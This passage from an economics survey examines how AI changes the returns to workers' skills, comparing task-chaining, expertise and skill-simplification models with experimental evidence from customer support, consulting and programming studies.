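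The 2026 version also projects that, across the economy, the returns to social skills and to manual work with no fixed routine rise, while the return to analytical skills falls. Espinal Maya's augmentable skill includes both strategic reasoning and complex communication, whose returns move in opposite directions in this projection. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners because analytical skills are more common among the well paid. The average effect is small, at most about 3 percent at any level of pay.

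These are projections that assume a certain amount of automation. The ratings behind them date from 2023, and AI can now do more than the raters expected then. If moderate exposure to AI helps occupations and high exposure harms them, better AI could move some from moderate to high exposure.

The model also keeps each occupation's remaining tasks together in one job. Gans, in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), argues that firms will often regroup them into different jobs. If AI reads a hospital's scans, the hospital might combine advising other doctors with supervising the AI in one broad job, or give each task to a specialist. A skill that had no effect on pay could then become the main influence on it, and a skill that used to determine pay could stop affecting it.

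### Why AI may take over a step that people do better

Whether a skill remains in use also depends on where it comes in the sequence of work. In the standard framework, people keep the tasks they can do at lower cost than AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that this can fail when tasks follow one another. They divide work into ordered steps, which correspond to tasks in the standard framework. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, while the person checks only the last.

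An attempt at a chain succeeds only if AI gets every step right, and the person repeats it until it does. If checking the last step, $r$, takes time $t_r$ and AI succeeds at step $i$ with probability $q_i$, a chain from step $\ell$ to step $r$ takes an expected

$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell\,q_{\ell+1}\cdots q_r}.$$

Adding a step lowers the chance of success but doesn't add another check. Demirer and colleagues give a three-step example in which the times can be read as minutes.

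| | By hand | One check of AI's work | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If AI did step 2 separately, checking its work would take nearly 12 minutes, while a person could do the step in 6. A firm that looked at each step alone would therefore give only step 3 to AI, and the job would take 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three steps in a chain, the job takes 15.6 minutes. The chain succeeds only about one time in four, but each attempt takes only 4 minutes to check, and nobody has to spend 25 minutes on step 1. If a person did step 2, someone would have to do or check step 1 first.

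Someone whose skill lies in step 2 therefore loses the work even though AI has not become good at it. In the O-ring example, automating one task makes skill at the next more valuable, but here reliable AI on either side of a human step can make that step's skill worthless to the firm. The results differ because handing work back to a person has a cost, which Gans and Goldfarb's model leaves out.

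Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check catches every error and takes no longer for a long chain than for a single step. The example still holds if the check takes somewhat longer, since it could take 9 minutes instead of 4 before the chain cost as much as leaving steps 1 and 2 to a person. Assuming that the check catches every error is a more serious problem, because a mistake in fetching the data may not show in a well-written report. A firm that fears such mistakes has reason to keep a person in the middle of the chain.

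The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, AI is fairly good at two of a job's four steps. If those two steps are next to each other, AI does both and the job takes 24.2 minutes. If a difficult step separates them, using AI saves no time, and the job takes 28 minutes by hand. An exposure index would give both jobs the same score.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use its models for. They took the order of steps from descriptions of business processes compiled by practitioners, and for a wider range of occupations they had a language model order the tasks. In both sets of data, the steps that AI does occur in unbroken runs more often than they would by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in jobs where it does the neighbouring steps. Among jobs with the same share of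 steps that AI can do, AI does less where those steps are scattered.

The comparison of similar steps in different jobs is the most useful of these, because it rules out the explanation that AI is better at some kinds of step. Differences between the jobs could still explain the result. If all the material for a job is already on a computer, AI would be easier to use for both a step and its neighbours, even if nobody chained them together. The data contain no wages, so they can't be used to test whether people whose steps fall between automated ones earn less.

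## Does a more productive skill earn more when AI lets more people do the work?

Suppose AI makes translators 20 percent more productive, and also opens the job to people who know the foreign language less well. The first change tends to raise translators' pay and the second tends to lower it. If the elasticity of substitution between occupations is a constant, $\sigma_O$, and nothing else in the economy changes, the wage changes by

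$$d\ln w = \left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma_O}\right)d\ln a \;-\; \frac{1}{\sigma_O}\,d\ln L,$$

where $a$ is output per worker and $L$ is the number of workers in the occupation. With $\sigma_O$ at 2, the two terms have equal weight.

| Rise in productivity | Rise in number of translators | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | +10% |
| 20% | 20% | none |
| 20% | 50% | −11% |

In Espinal Maya's model, the premium for an amplified skill does not depend on how many people have that skill, so the model has no counterpart to the second term. Three recent papers focus on the supply of qualified people.

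### Expertise as a barrier to entry

In 1980, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. By 2018, the number of accounting clerks had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks had grown from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43.

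In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to which tasks remained after computers took over the others. Accounting clerks lost the easier part of their job, such as recording transactions, and spent more time on problems that require training. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

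In their model, tasks lie on a line in order of the expertise they require. Workers can do every task up to their own level and none above it. Generic tasks, which anyone can do but machines cannot, are at the bottom. Each occupation combines some generic tasks with all the expert tasks up to its hardest one, and its workers have to do every task that machines don't. Automation starts with the easiest expert tasks and moves up the line.

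In a hypothetical occupation, half of the tasks are generic and the hardest task requires expertise of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. When machines can do expert tasks up to 0.3, they do a quarter of the job. Workers produce more, and nobody with less expertise can join them, so their wage rises. It keeps rising as automation approaches 0.6. When machines take over the hardest task, only generic tasks remain and anyone can enter. Employment jumps, and the wage drops at once to that of jobs that need no expertise. Workers in an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.8 gain from the same advance, because the task at 0.6 was one of their easier ones.

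These results hold only if the elasticity between occupations is above 1. Below 1, the first term of the wage formula turns negative, and higher productivity alone could reduce experts' pay. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that demand for bookkeeping may simply have stopped growing, which would also explain why there are fewer accounting clerks.

The formal model also doesn't fully support the paper's summary of it. In the model, automation never makes an occupation's hardest task harder, so it never disqualifies anyone. The number of workers in an expert occupation stays the same and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. The prediction that losing easy tasks narrows entry comes from the data analysis, where Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks instead of the expertise of its hardest task. That average can rise when easy tasks are removed.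 Using the average is reasonable for a clerk who used to solve problems for an hour a day and now does so all day, but it is an addition to the model.

### Measuring expertise by its vocabulary

Autor and Thompson measure expertise by the words in official descriptions of job tasks. Specialists invent words for things they often discuss, so an expert word is rare and belongs to a predictable field. "Elasticity" and "pernicious" are both rare, but "elasticity" signals more expertise because it nearly always concerns economics, while "pernicious" could appear anywhere. They score each word with a frequency guide for teachers, correct the scores with a list of words that ten-year-olds know, and average the scores across the words in each task and then across the tasks in each occupation.

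Across 303 occupations in 2018, those scoring one standard deviation higher on this crude measure of expertise paid about 36 percent more, or 19 percent more among occupations with similar shares of graduates. The measure works badly for managers, whose job descriptions consist of vague phrases about improving efficiency. Managerial occupations with higher scores pay less.

The paper measures how jobs changed by comparing task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a reworded task still counts as the same task. File clerks, for example, used to punch cards and now enter data into computers. The table shows how each kind of change is associated with wages and employment, holding the other kind fixed.

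| Change in the occupation | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent | +3.3% | +14% |

An occupation that gains tasks has more work to offer, so pay and employment both rise. An occupation that comes to require more expertise has fewer qualified candidates, so pay rises and employment falls. A model in which automation only reduces demand for workers can't easily produce the result in the table's first row. Whether tasks are added or removed matters less than which tasks they are, since wages fell both where expert tasks disappeared and where inexpert ones were added.

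These effects are still modest, with changes in expertise alone explaining about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson also can't tell with confidence how much of the change in pay went to people who already held the jobs and how much came from a change in who held them. If accounting firms replaced their less able clerks with abler ones, clerks' average pay could rise even if no skill earned more than before.

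For a stronger test, the paper uses only the jobs as they were in 1977 to calculate how the expertise of each occupation would change if all its routine tasks vanished. Relative wages later rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss, by about the same amount per unit of predicted change. For employment, the predicted pattern appears clearly only when the regression leaves out four occupations, including telephone operators, in which employment collapsed. The model rules out such a collapse because every occupation in it keeps some tasks that only people can do. AI may cause employment to collapse in more occupations.

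### The race between productivity and scarcity

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) applies this framework to AI and adds a second way for a job to become easier. Besides removing a task from the job, AI can help a person do the task with less expertise. For example, a nurse with an AI adviser might carry out part of a diagnosis that used to need a doctor.

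Each occupation in their model has a minimum level of expertise, and workers choose among the jobs they qualify for. AI raises productivity, which increases demand for the occupation's workers, and lowers the minimum, which increases their supply. The wage depends on which effect is larger, with the elasticity of demand setting their relative weight, as in the formula for translators. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this the productivity–scarcity race, and measure each side of it with an index:

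- **Potential Productivity Gain** averages the time that AI saves on each of an occupation's tasks, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.
- **Potential Supply Shift** counts the additional workers who would qualify after AI lowers the minimum.

The second index depends on how many people are just below the old minimum, so jobs with the same exposure score can have very different supply shifts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 workers, 300 have an expertise of 40 on a scale of 100 and nobody is between 50 and 90. If AI lowers the requirement for every job by 10 points, a job that required 50 gains 300 potential recruits, while a job that required 90 gains none. In the American data, the supply shift grows with an occupation's expertise, then likewise falls sharply at the top.

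The estimated distribution of expertise is based on the requirements of the jobs people hold, as though nobody were overqualified. This is a weakness because, if many nurses already know more than their job demands, the top occupations are less protected than the index implies.

The two indices come from language models' ratings of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. With these ratings as inputs, the paper's model produces the following results.

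| Occupations | Productivity gain | New candidates | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid | Small | Few | Rise, as some workers leave for better jobs |
| Upper-middle | Large | Many | The two effects pull against each other |
| Highest-paid | Largest | Few | Rise sharply |

Productivity wins the race, so wage inequality between occupations increases on balance.

A dynamic version of the model replaces the single scale of expertise with the cost of retraining from each occupation to every other, since a nurse can retrain more easily as a doctor than as a lawyer. When AI only reduces these costs, wage inequality between occupations eventually falls by about 9 percent. High-paid office jobs gain workers and lose some of their wage advantage, while low-paid service jobs lose workers and pay slightly more. About four fifths of this change happens within nine years. The 9 percent figure excludes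 any effect of AI on productivity, so it is not a forecast of AI's total effect.

### Amplification, automation and simplification in one equation

Both of these papers treat expertise as a threshold that a worker either meets or misses. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let people do work they are underqualified for, but less productively. The output of task $\tau$ in occupation $j$ is

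$$y_\tau = \gamma_\tau\, f(h, r_\tau)\,\ell_\tau + \psi_\tau k_\tau,$$

where the last term applies only if the task belongs to $\mathcal{A}_j$, the set of the occupation's tasks that machines can do. As before, $\ell_\tau$ is labour, here the share of a worker's time, $k_\tau$ is capital and $\psi_\tau$ is the productivity of that capital. The worker's skills are $h$, and $r_\tau$ lists the level of each skill that the task requires, from 1 to 7. The function $f$ measures how well the two match. AI can change three things:

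- **Amplification** raises $\gamma_\tau$, which makes everyone who does the task more productive by the same percentage.
- **Automation** adds tasks to $\mathcal{A}_j$. The model assumes that machines do these tasks more cheaply than people, so people stop doing them.
- **Simplification** lowers $r_\tau$, the skill that the task requires.

The matching function is

$$f(h,r_\tau)=\prod_s h_s^{\omega_s}\,\exp\!\left(-\eta\,\min\{h_s-r_{\tau,s},\,0\}^2\right).$$

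The first factor makes people with more of skill $s$ better at every task. The second lowers the productivity only of people who fall short of the requirement. The estimate of $\eta$ is 0.044, so a worker who is one point short in one skill loses 4.3 percent. The loss grows quickly with the shortfall, because the formula squares it. The next table uses this estimate to compare a one-point simplification with a 20 percent amplification.

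| Points short of the requirement | Productivity loss before AI | Gain from simplification | Gain from amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 4.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 16% | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 20% |

Althoff and Reichardt included simplification because of experiments in which novices gain most from AI. Amplification, by contrast, leaves the ratio of any two workers' productivity unchanged.

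### Why equal amplification barely moves relative wages

The wage of a worker with skills $h$ in occupation $j$ is

$$w_j(h) = p_j\,\Gamma_j^{\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}\left(\sum_{\tau\notin\mathcal{A}_j}\theta_{j,\tau}\,\big(\gamma_\tau f(h,r_\tau)\big)^{\lambda-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{\lambda-1}},$$

where $p_j$ is the price of what the occupation produces, $\Gamma_j$ is the share of its revenue that goes to workers, and $\theta_{j,\tau}$ is the importance of each task. If AI raises every $\gamma_\tau$ by 20 percent, this factor comes out of the brackets, and everyone in the occupation earns 20 percent more at a given price. The gap between a good and a mediocre worker stays the same in percentage terms. Amplifying only some tasks changes the gap only if those tasks need an unusual mix of skills.

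When an occupation becomes more productive, the price of its output falls, which offsets much of the gain in its workers' pay. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between occupations, $\sigma_O$, to 1.57. At that value, if the workers in one occupation become 20 percent more productive and nobody changes jobs, the price of their output falls by 11 percent and their pay rises by only 7 percent. People who move in from other occupations reduce the gain further.

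The result within occupations largely follows from the definition of amplification, because the model classifies any change as simplification if it helps less skilled workers more. Espinal Maya's amplification is different because it multiplies the contribution of one skill, so people with more judgement gain more. The nearest equivalent in Althoff and Reichardt's model would be a rise in $\omega_s$, the general return to a skill, which they hold fixed. Their finding that amplification has little effect on inequality is therefore weak evidence against a premium for judgement.

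### Estimating the model

The estimates come from the same survey that Freund and Mann used, which has followed a group of people in the United States since 1979. Freund and Mann inferred skills from pay and job choices, whereas Althoff and Reichardt use aptitude tests and questionnaires that participants completed when young. These give each person separate scores for manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills.

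The paper then relates log wages to a person's occupation, skills and shortfalls. The part of the wage common to everyone in an occupation gives the price of its output, and the other coefficients give $\omega$ and $\eta$. The paper also corrects for people choosing jobs in which they do unusually well. Mathematical and social skills have the highest returns.

Skills also change over a career. People learn more from tasks somewhat beyond their current ability than from tasks that are easy or far too hard. The model applies this rule to each person's job history to estimate their later skills. Changing occupation is estimated to be as unwelcome as a 29 percent loss of pay. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\lambda$, is set to 0.49, a value taken from earlier research. Because it is below 1, tasks within a job are complements.

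The estimated model closely matches average pay by occupation but understates inequality. A worker at the 90th percentile of wages earns 2.96 times as much as one at the 10th percentile in the model, but 4.01 times as much in the survey.

### Who gains in the moderate scenario?

Althoff and Reichardt consider slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of the time tasks take, can do 22 percent of tasks alone, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one point. After the economy adjusts, average wages are 28 percent higher and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages is 24 percent lower. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress.

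Amplification alone raises average wages by 22 percent, and automation alone by 8 percent. Much of that 8 percent follows from two inputs, because saving 27 percent of the cost of 22 percent of tasks cuts total costs by 6 percent. Simplification lowers average wages by 3 percent. It makes people more productive at first, but they learn less from easier tasks and end up with less skill. Simplification also accounts for the whole fall in inequality, and without it inequality would rise slightly.

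The returns to all five skills fall, most for verbal skill and least for manual and mathematical skill. Mechanics, engineering and architecture become more valuable relative to the average college subject, while law, philosophy and political science become less valuable. The effects on new workers are small. One more point of verbal skill reduces a new worker's gain from AI by the equivalent of 0.8 percent of pay, and by the paper's estimates new workers rarely differ by a whole point.

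The ratings behind these results show the strongest simplification in time management, writing, judgement and decision-making, and critical thinking, which is a difficulty for any theory in which AI favours judgement. Espinal Maya classes much the same abilities as ones that AI amplifies. Both could be right, because AI can make good judgement more productive while also letting people with less of it do the work. The return to social skills falls in these results but rises in Freund and Mann's projection, which leaves out simplification.

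Employment and pay often move in opposite directions, as they do in Autor and Thompson's data. Scientists, architects and engineers have the largest increases in employment share and the largest falls in average wages. Part of each fall comes from less skilled people entering the occupation, so it overstates the loss to those already there. As a check on the model, Althoff and Reichardt point to American radiologists, whose numbers grew faster than average between 2016 and 2024 while their pay grew more slowly. The model predicts this pattern, but it is a model of generative AI, and most of the period came before that technology.

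Althoff and Reichardt's conclusion about inequality contradicts Hosseini and Lichtinger's, although both papers find that lower skill requirements narrow wage gaps. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare only average wages between occupations, whereas Althoff and Reichardt include gaps within occupations, which simplification also narrows. The two papers also treat productivity differently. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper, the most expert occupations gain the most, which widens the gaps between occupations. Althoff and Reichardt first count part of AI's time saving as simplification and then count the rest as amplification, and the low elasticity between occupations dampens any uneven gains that remain.

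### What happens when adopting AI is costly?

These figures assume that everyone uses AI, but less educated workers have adopted it more slowly, even though simplification would help them most. Althoff and Reichardt therefore add an adoption cost equal to a fixed share of a worker's output. A firm adopts AI for a worker only if doing so raises the worker's output after subtracting this cost and payments for the machines.

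They set the costs so that the model matches the use of AI at work reported in American surveys from 2024. The costs come to 28 percent of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22 percent for the quarter who learn fastest. Inequality still falls, by 15 percent instead of 24, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. A cost of a quarter of output more than cancels the gain for a worker whose pay AI would otherwise raise by 28 percent. Because the average barely changes, large gains for low earners have to come with losses for others.

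The 0.3 percent is probably too pessimistic as a long-run estimate. The model applies the cost in every period, although training and reorganisation are mostly one-off expenses. It also attributes all non-use of AI in 2024 to a loss of output, even when an employer had banned it or a worker had not yet tried it. Althoff and Reichardt call the estimates with these costs conservative. The estimates still show that the average gain is much more sensitive to these costs than the fall in inequality is.

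### Ratings made by AI models

No one can yet observe how moderate progress in AI will affect every task in the economy, so Althoff and Reichardt use language models to estimate the effects. Their main results use ratings from Qwen 2.5. They compare its estimates of time saved with the results of 20 experiments and conclude that the two agree.

Qwen's ratings match the experimental results only on average. The experiments found effects ranging from a 19 percent loss of time to a 65 percent gain in output, with a mean of about 24 percent. The mean rating for the same activities is 29 percent. But Qwen rated 17 of the 20 cases at 30 percent, including the one in which AI slowed programmers down. The ratings may be good enough to estimate the average effect on wages, but they are little use for identifying which tasks AI helps most. This weakness matters less for inequality, because uneven amplification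 has little effect on it in the model.

Errors in the simplification ratings would matter more. Two economists rated the skills that tasks in their own occupation require, with and without AI. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the language models' average ratings without AI, and 0.68 with AI. Both correlations measure agreement about the level of skill required, but the result depends only on how far AI lowers that level. Raters could agree on the levels with and without AI and still disagree about the reduction, because a hard task usually remains harder than an easy one after AI arrives.

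Job advertisements provide a better check because they show changes over time. Before 2022, the expertise that advertisements asked for followed similar trends in occupations with high and low predicted simplification. By early 2026, it had fallen 0.4 standard deviations more for each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification. This supports the ranking of occupations, but not the size of the reductions. The occupations may also have differed in other ways after 2022, such as how often employers used AI to write the advertisements.

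The paper calculates amplification by subtracting the average effect of simplification from AI's total effect on productivity. If the language models' ratings exaggerate simplification, the paper understates amplification and overstates the fall in inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger use similar ratings, and advise caution about their ratings of how AI changes expertise. They found that people more often hand over to AI the tasks rated as automatable, and more often use it for guidance on tasks rated as easier with help. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of task, but not the predicted change in expertise.

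### Where the results fit among five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, divide technologies into five types. Four roughly correspond to changes in Althoff and Reichardt's equation: labour-augmenting technology raises $\gamma$, capital-augmenting technology raises $\psi$, automating technology enlarges $\mathcal{A}$, and expertise-levelling technology lowers $r$. The fifth, new task-creating technology, would add tasks to an occupation, which that model leaves out. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only this type unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new expertise. One of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance guides an untrained person through each repair, which makes a certified mechanic's training less scarce. Another advises mechanics on tests and procedures but still relies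 on their experience.

### Skills that workers can only sell together

So far, "the return to a skill" has meant a single number. James Heckman and José Scheinkman showed in 1987 that such a number may not exist, because a worker has to take all their skills to the same job. A hypothetical economy with two employers shows why.

| | Pay per unit of routine skill | Pay per unit of judgement |
|---|---|---|
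| Consultancy | 10 | 40 |
| Claims office | 30 | 20 |

Ana has one unit of routine skill and two of judgement. She would earn 90 at the consultancy and 70 at the claims office. Ben has two units of routine skill and one of judgement, and would earn 60 and 80. Each works where the pay is higher, so neither wants to move, even though a unit of judgement earns twice as much at the consultancy. If Ben could sell his judgement to the consultancy and his routine skill to the claims office, competition would close this gap.

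Now suppose AI amplifies judgement at the consultancy and raises its pay from 40 to 55. Ben would still earn only 75 there, so he stays. Judgement now earns 45 more than routine skill in one workplace and 10 less in the other. A single estimated premium would fall between these two figures and depend on how many people worked in each place. Heckman and Scheinkman tested the hypothesis of uniform prices in American earnings data and rejected it. In *Unbundling Labor*, Chris Edmond and Simon Mongey later studied how firms' choice of technology affects these differences.

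Automation can also change which employer a worker chooses. If AI also does routine work at the claims office and cuts the pay for that skill from 30 to 15, Ben would earn 50 there and 75 at the consultancy, so he would move. Automating routine work for one employer would then increase the supply of judgement to another, which puts downward pressure on the premium that amplification created.

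## Do experiments show AI raising the return to skill?

These models all depend on how much AI adds to the output of people with different levels of a skill. Althoff and Reichardt took that figure from language models' ratings, but an experiment can measure it directly by giving AI to randomly chosen workers and comparing their output with everyone else's. AI makes a skill more valuable only if it widens the difference in output between people with more of the skill and people with less. The average gain, which most experiments report first, doesn't show whether this happened.

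Suppose AI raises a novice's output from 2 units an hour to 2.7 and an expert's from 4 to 4.04. Both produce more, but the expert's lead shrinks from 2 units to 1.34. The return to skill is the slope of the line on a graph of output against skill. Here AI raises the line but makes it flatter, so the return to skill falls. The next table compares this hypothetical tool with two others.

| | Novice | Expert | Expert's lead | Expert's output as a multiple of the novice's |
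|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Tool that mostly helps novices | 2.7 | 4.04 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| Tool that adds 20% for everyone | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Tool that mostly helps experts | 2.1 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The tool that adds 20 percent to everyone's output widens the more skilled worker's lead in units, but that worker still produces twice as much as the less skilled one, so the return to skill would not change on the usual percentage measure. Only the last tool raises the return in both units and percentage terms.

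Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, built an experiment around the slope. They estimate

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H_i + \beta_2 T_i + \beta_3 H_i T_i + u_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is a person's score on a task, $H_i$ is 1 for more educated people and $T_i$ is 1 for people with access to AI. The gap between the two groups is $\beta_1$ without AI and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ with it. A positive $\beta_2$ means that AI helps the less educated group. AI raises the return to education only if $\beta_3$ is positive.

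### The early studies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company, most of them in the Philippines. An assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Managers gave agents access at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the study compares agents who had the tool with agents who did not have it yet or never got it.

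Access to the AI tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent. The most skilled fifth had no clear gain, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Sorting people by past performance can produce such a pattern by itself, because someone who has just had an unlucky month will usually do better in the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds, whereas luck alone would have lowered the top third's output.

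The tool's training helps explain the result. The AI company trained the model on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents, so new recruits received replies close to an expert's.

Two experiments from 2023, which Cruces and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern elsewhere. Noy and Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT wrote better and faster, and the weaker writers gained most. Dell'Acqua and co-authors tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The quality of work rose by about 43 percent for the weaker half and 17 percent for the stronger half, so the ratio of the stronger half's quality to the weaker half's fell by about 18 percent. But on a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI did worse than those without it.

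### A comparison across levels of education

Firms tend to hire people of similar ability for a given job, so studies inside firms miss most of the differences between people that matter for wage inequality. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults in late 2025 and grouped them by whether they had completed more than half of a post-secondary program. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, read a short report with a figure and a table, and replied with a diagnosis and a solution. About half of them could consult an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. A language model graded the replies, and two economics students who graded a tenth of them gave similar scores.

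The table gives scores in standard deviations, with the average of less educated people without AI set to zero.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.41 |

The last figure is $\beta_3$. AI closed three quarters of the gap in scores, and less educated people with AI scored far above more educated people without it. The maximum score of 10 may exaggerate the narrowing somewhat, since 21 percent of the more educated group with AI scored at least 9.75, compared with 13 percent of the less educated group. The more educated group's small lead in speed did not narrow.

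Among participants who used the assistant, 64 percent pasted a full AI-written text into their reply, and less educated people did so more often. For many of them, AI did the task. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe such gains as "passive pasting" and consider them closer to automation than to learning. These gains are also poor evidence of whether AI amplifies human skill.

### Less return to skill, or more skill?

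AI can narrow a performance gap by making skill matter less or by making novices more skilled. To help distinguish the two, Cruces and colleagues took the AI away immediately after the main task and asked everyone to explain the root of the problem and answer two questions about it. Less educated people who had used AI did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who had not, a small gain compared with 1.24 on the main task. The gap between the education groups was 0.20 standard deviations among people who had used AI and 0.30 among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. So AI mostly reduced how much education mattered for the task and left the underlying difference in ability largely unchanged.

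Among people who had asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who spent longer on the task scored about the same on it as those who spent less time. In the follow-up, they scored 0.67 standard deviations higher. Time spent was not randomly assigned, so the gap may arise because more diligent people both work longer and remember more.

The customer-support study covers a longer period. When the assistant crashed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. The benefit grew with the length of exposure and appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. Crashes were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but some of the novices' gain at that company seems to have come from learning.

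### When the best workers lose

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial of customer support at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience had access to an AI assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The next table shows the effect of access on customers' ratings, which run from 1 to 5.

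| Agents, by rating before the trial | Effect on rating |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | no clear effect |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

The best agents received suggestions that were no worse, and they used them less than half as often as the weakest agents did. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how the best agents worked. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the best agents used AI, they spent more time in other chats and took 9 percent longer to reply. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes.

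There is some reason to doubt the effect sizes in the table. Customers rate only about 15 percent of chats, so luck partly determines which agents are in the lowest fifth, and some of those agents' ratings would have risen without the assistant. Comparing them with similar agents who had no assistant should remove this rise and leave an estimated effect smaller than the raw change in ratings. But the ratings of the lowest fifth with the assistant rose by 0.80, almost exactly the estimated effect. Either the agents without the assistant had no such rise, or the estimate includes some of it.

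A high customer rating also doesn't necessarily mean the problem was solved. The assistant had no clear effect on how often customers returned with the same problem within three days, except among the best agents, whose customers returned slightly more often. Company rules determine which solutions an agent may offer, and the AI didn't change those rules. For most agents, then, AI narrowed the gap in how customers felt about the service, but there is little sign that it changed whose customers got their problems solved.

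### Studies in which the more skilled gained most

Cruces and colleagues also describe two experiments with the opposite result. Otis and co-authors gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, Roldan found that more able debaters gained more from AI.

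The evidence from programming is mixed. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and co-authors found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and by more for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, reach a different conclusion from contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and followed developers until the end of 2024, when AI wrote about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. Going from no AI use to that level was associated with 6.2 percent more contributions from senior developers and no detectable increase from junior ones, although the juniors used AI more.

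Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to spot mistakes in the AI's code. However, the developers they studied chose when to use AI, and someone who starts a big project may both contribute more and turn to AI more often. The randomised trials are therefore better evidence for the effect of having access to a coding assistant, though the GitHub data cover years of ordinary work instead of a short trial.

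Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, come nearest to measuring the skill that matters when people work with AI. Their participants studied a technical subject on their own, either with a language model or with traditional materials. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from AI, while university grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse. Part of the skill, such as knowing how to prompt a model, is useless without AI, so its return can only rise when AI arrives. That shows a new skill becoming valuable, which is different from AI amplifying one that employers already paid for.

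One widely cited paper no longer counts as evidence. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported in 2024 that an AI tool helped materials scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. Economists also cited its claim that the best scientists gained most. The author's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disowned the paper in May 2025 after an internal review. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, Acemoglu and Autor, who are thanked in the paper, say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

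### Experienced programmers, a year apart

In a randomized experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers working on code they knew well, a group that should benefit if AI amplifies expertise. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested 16 developers on 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, which was mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

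METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out a whole programming task by themselves. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero.

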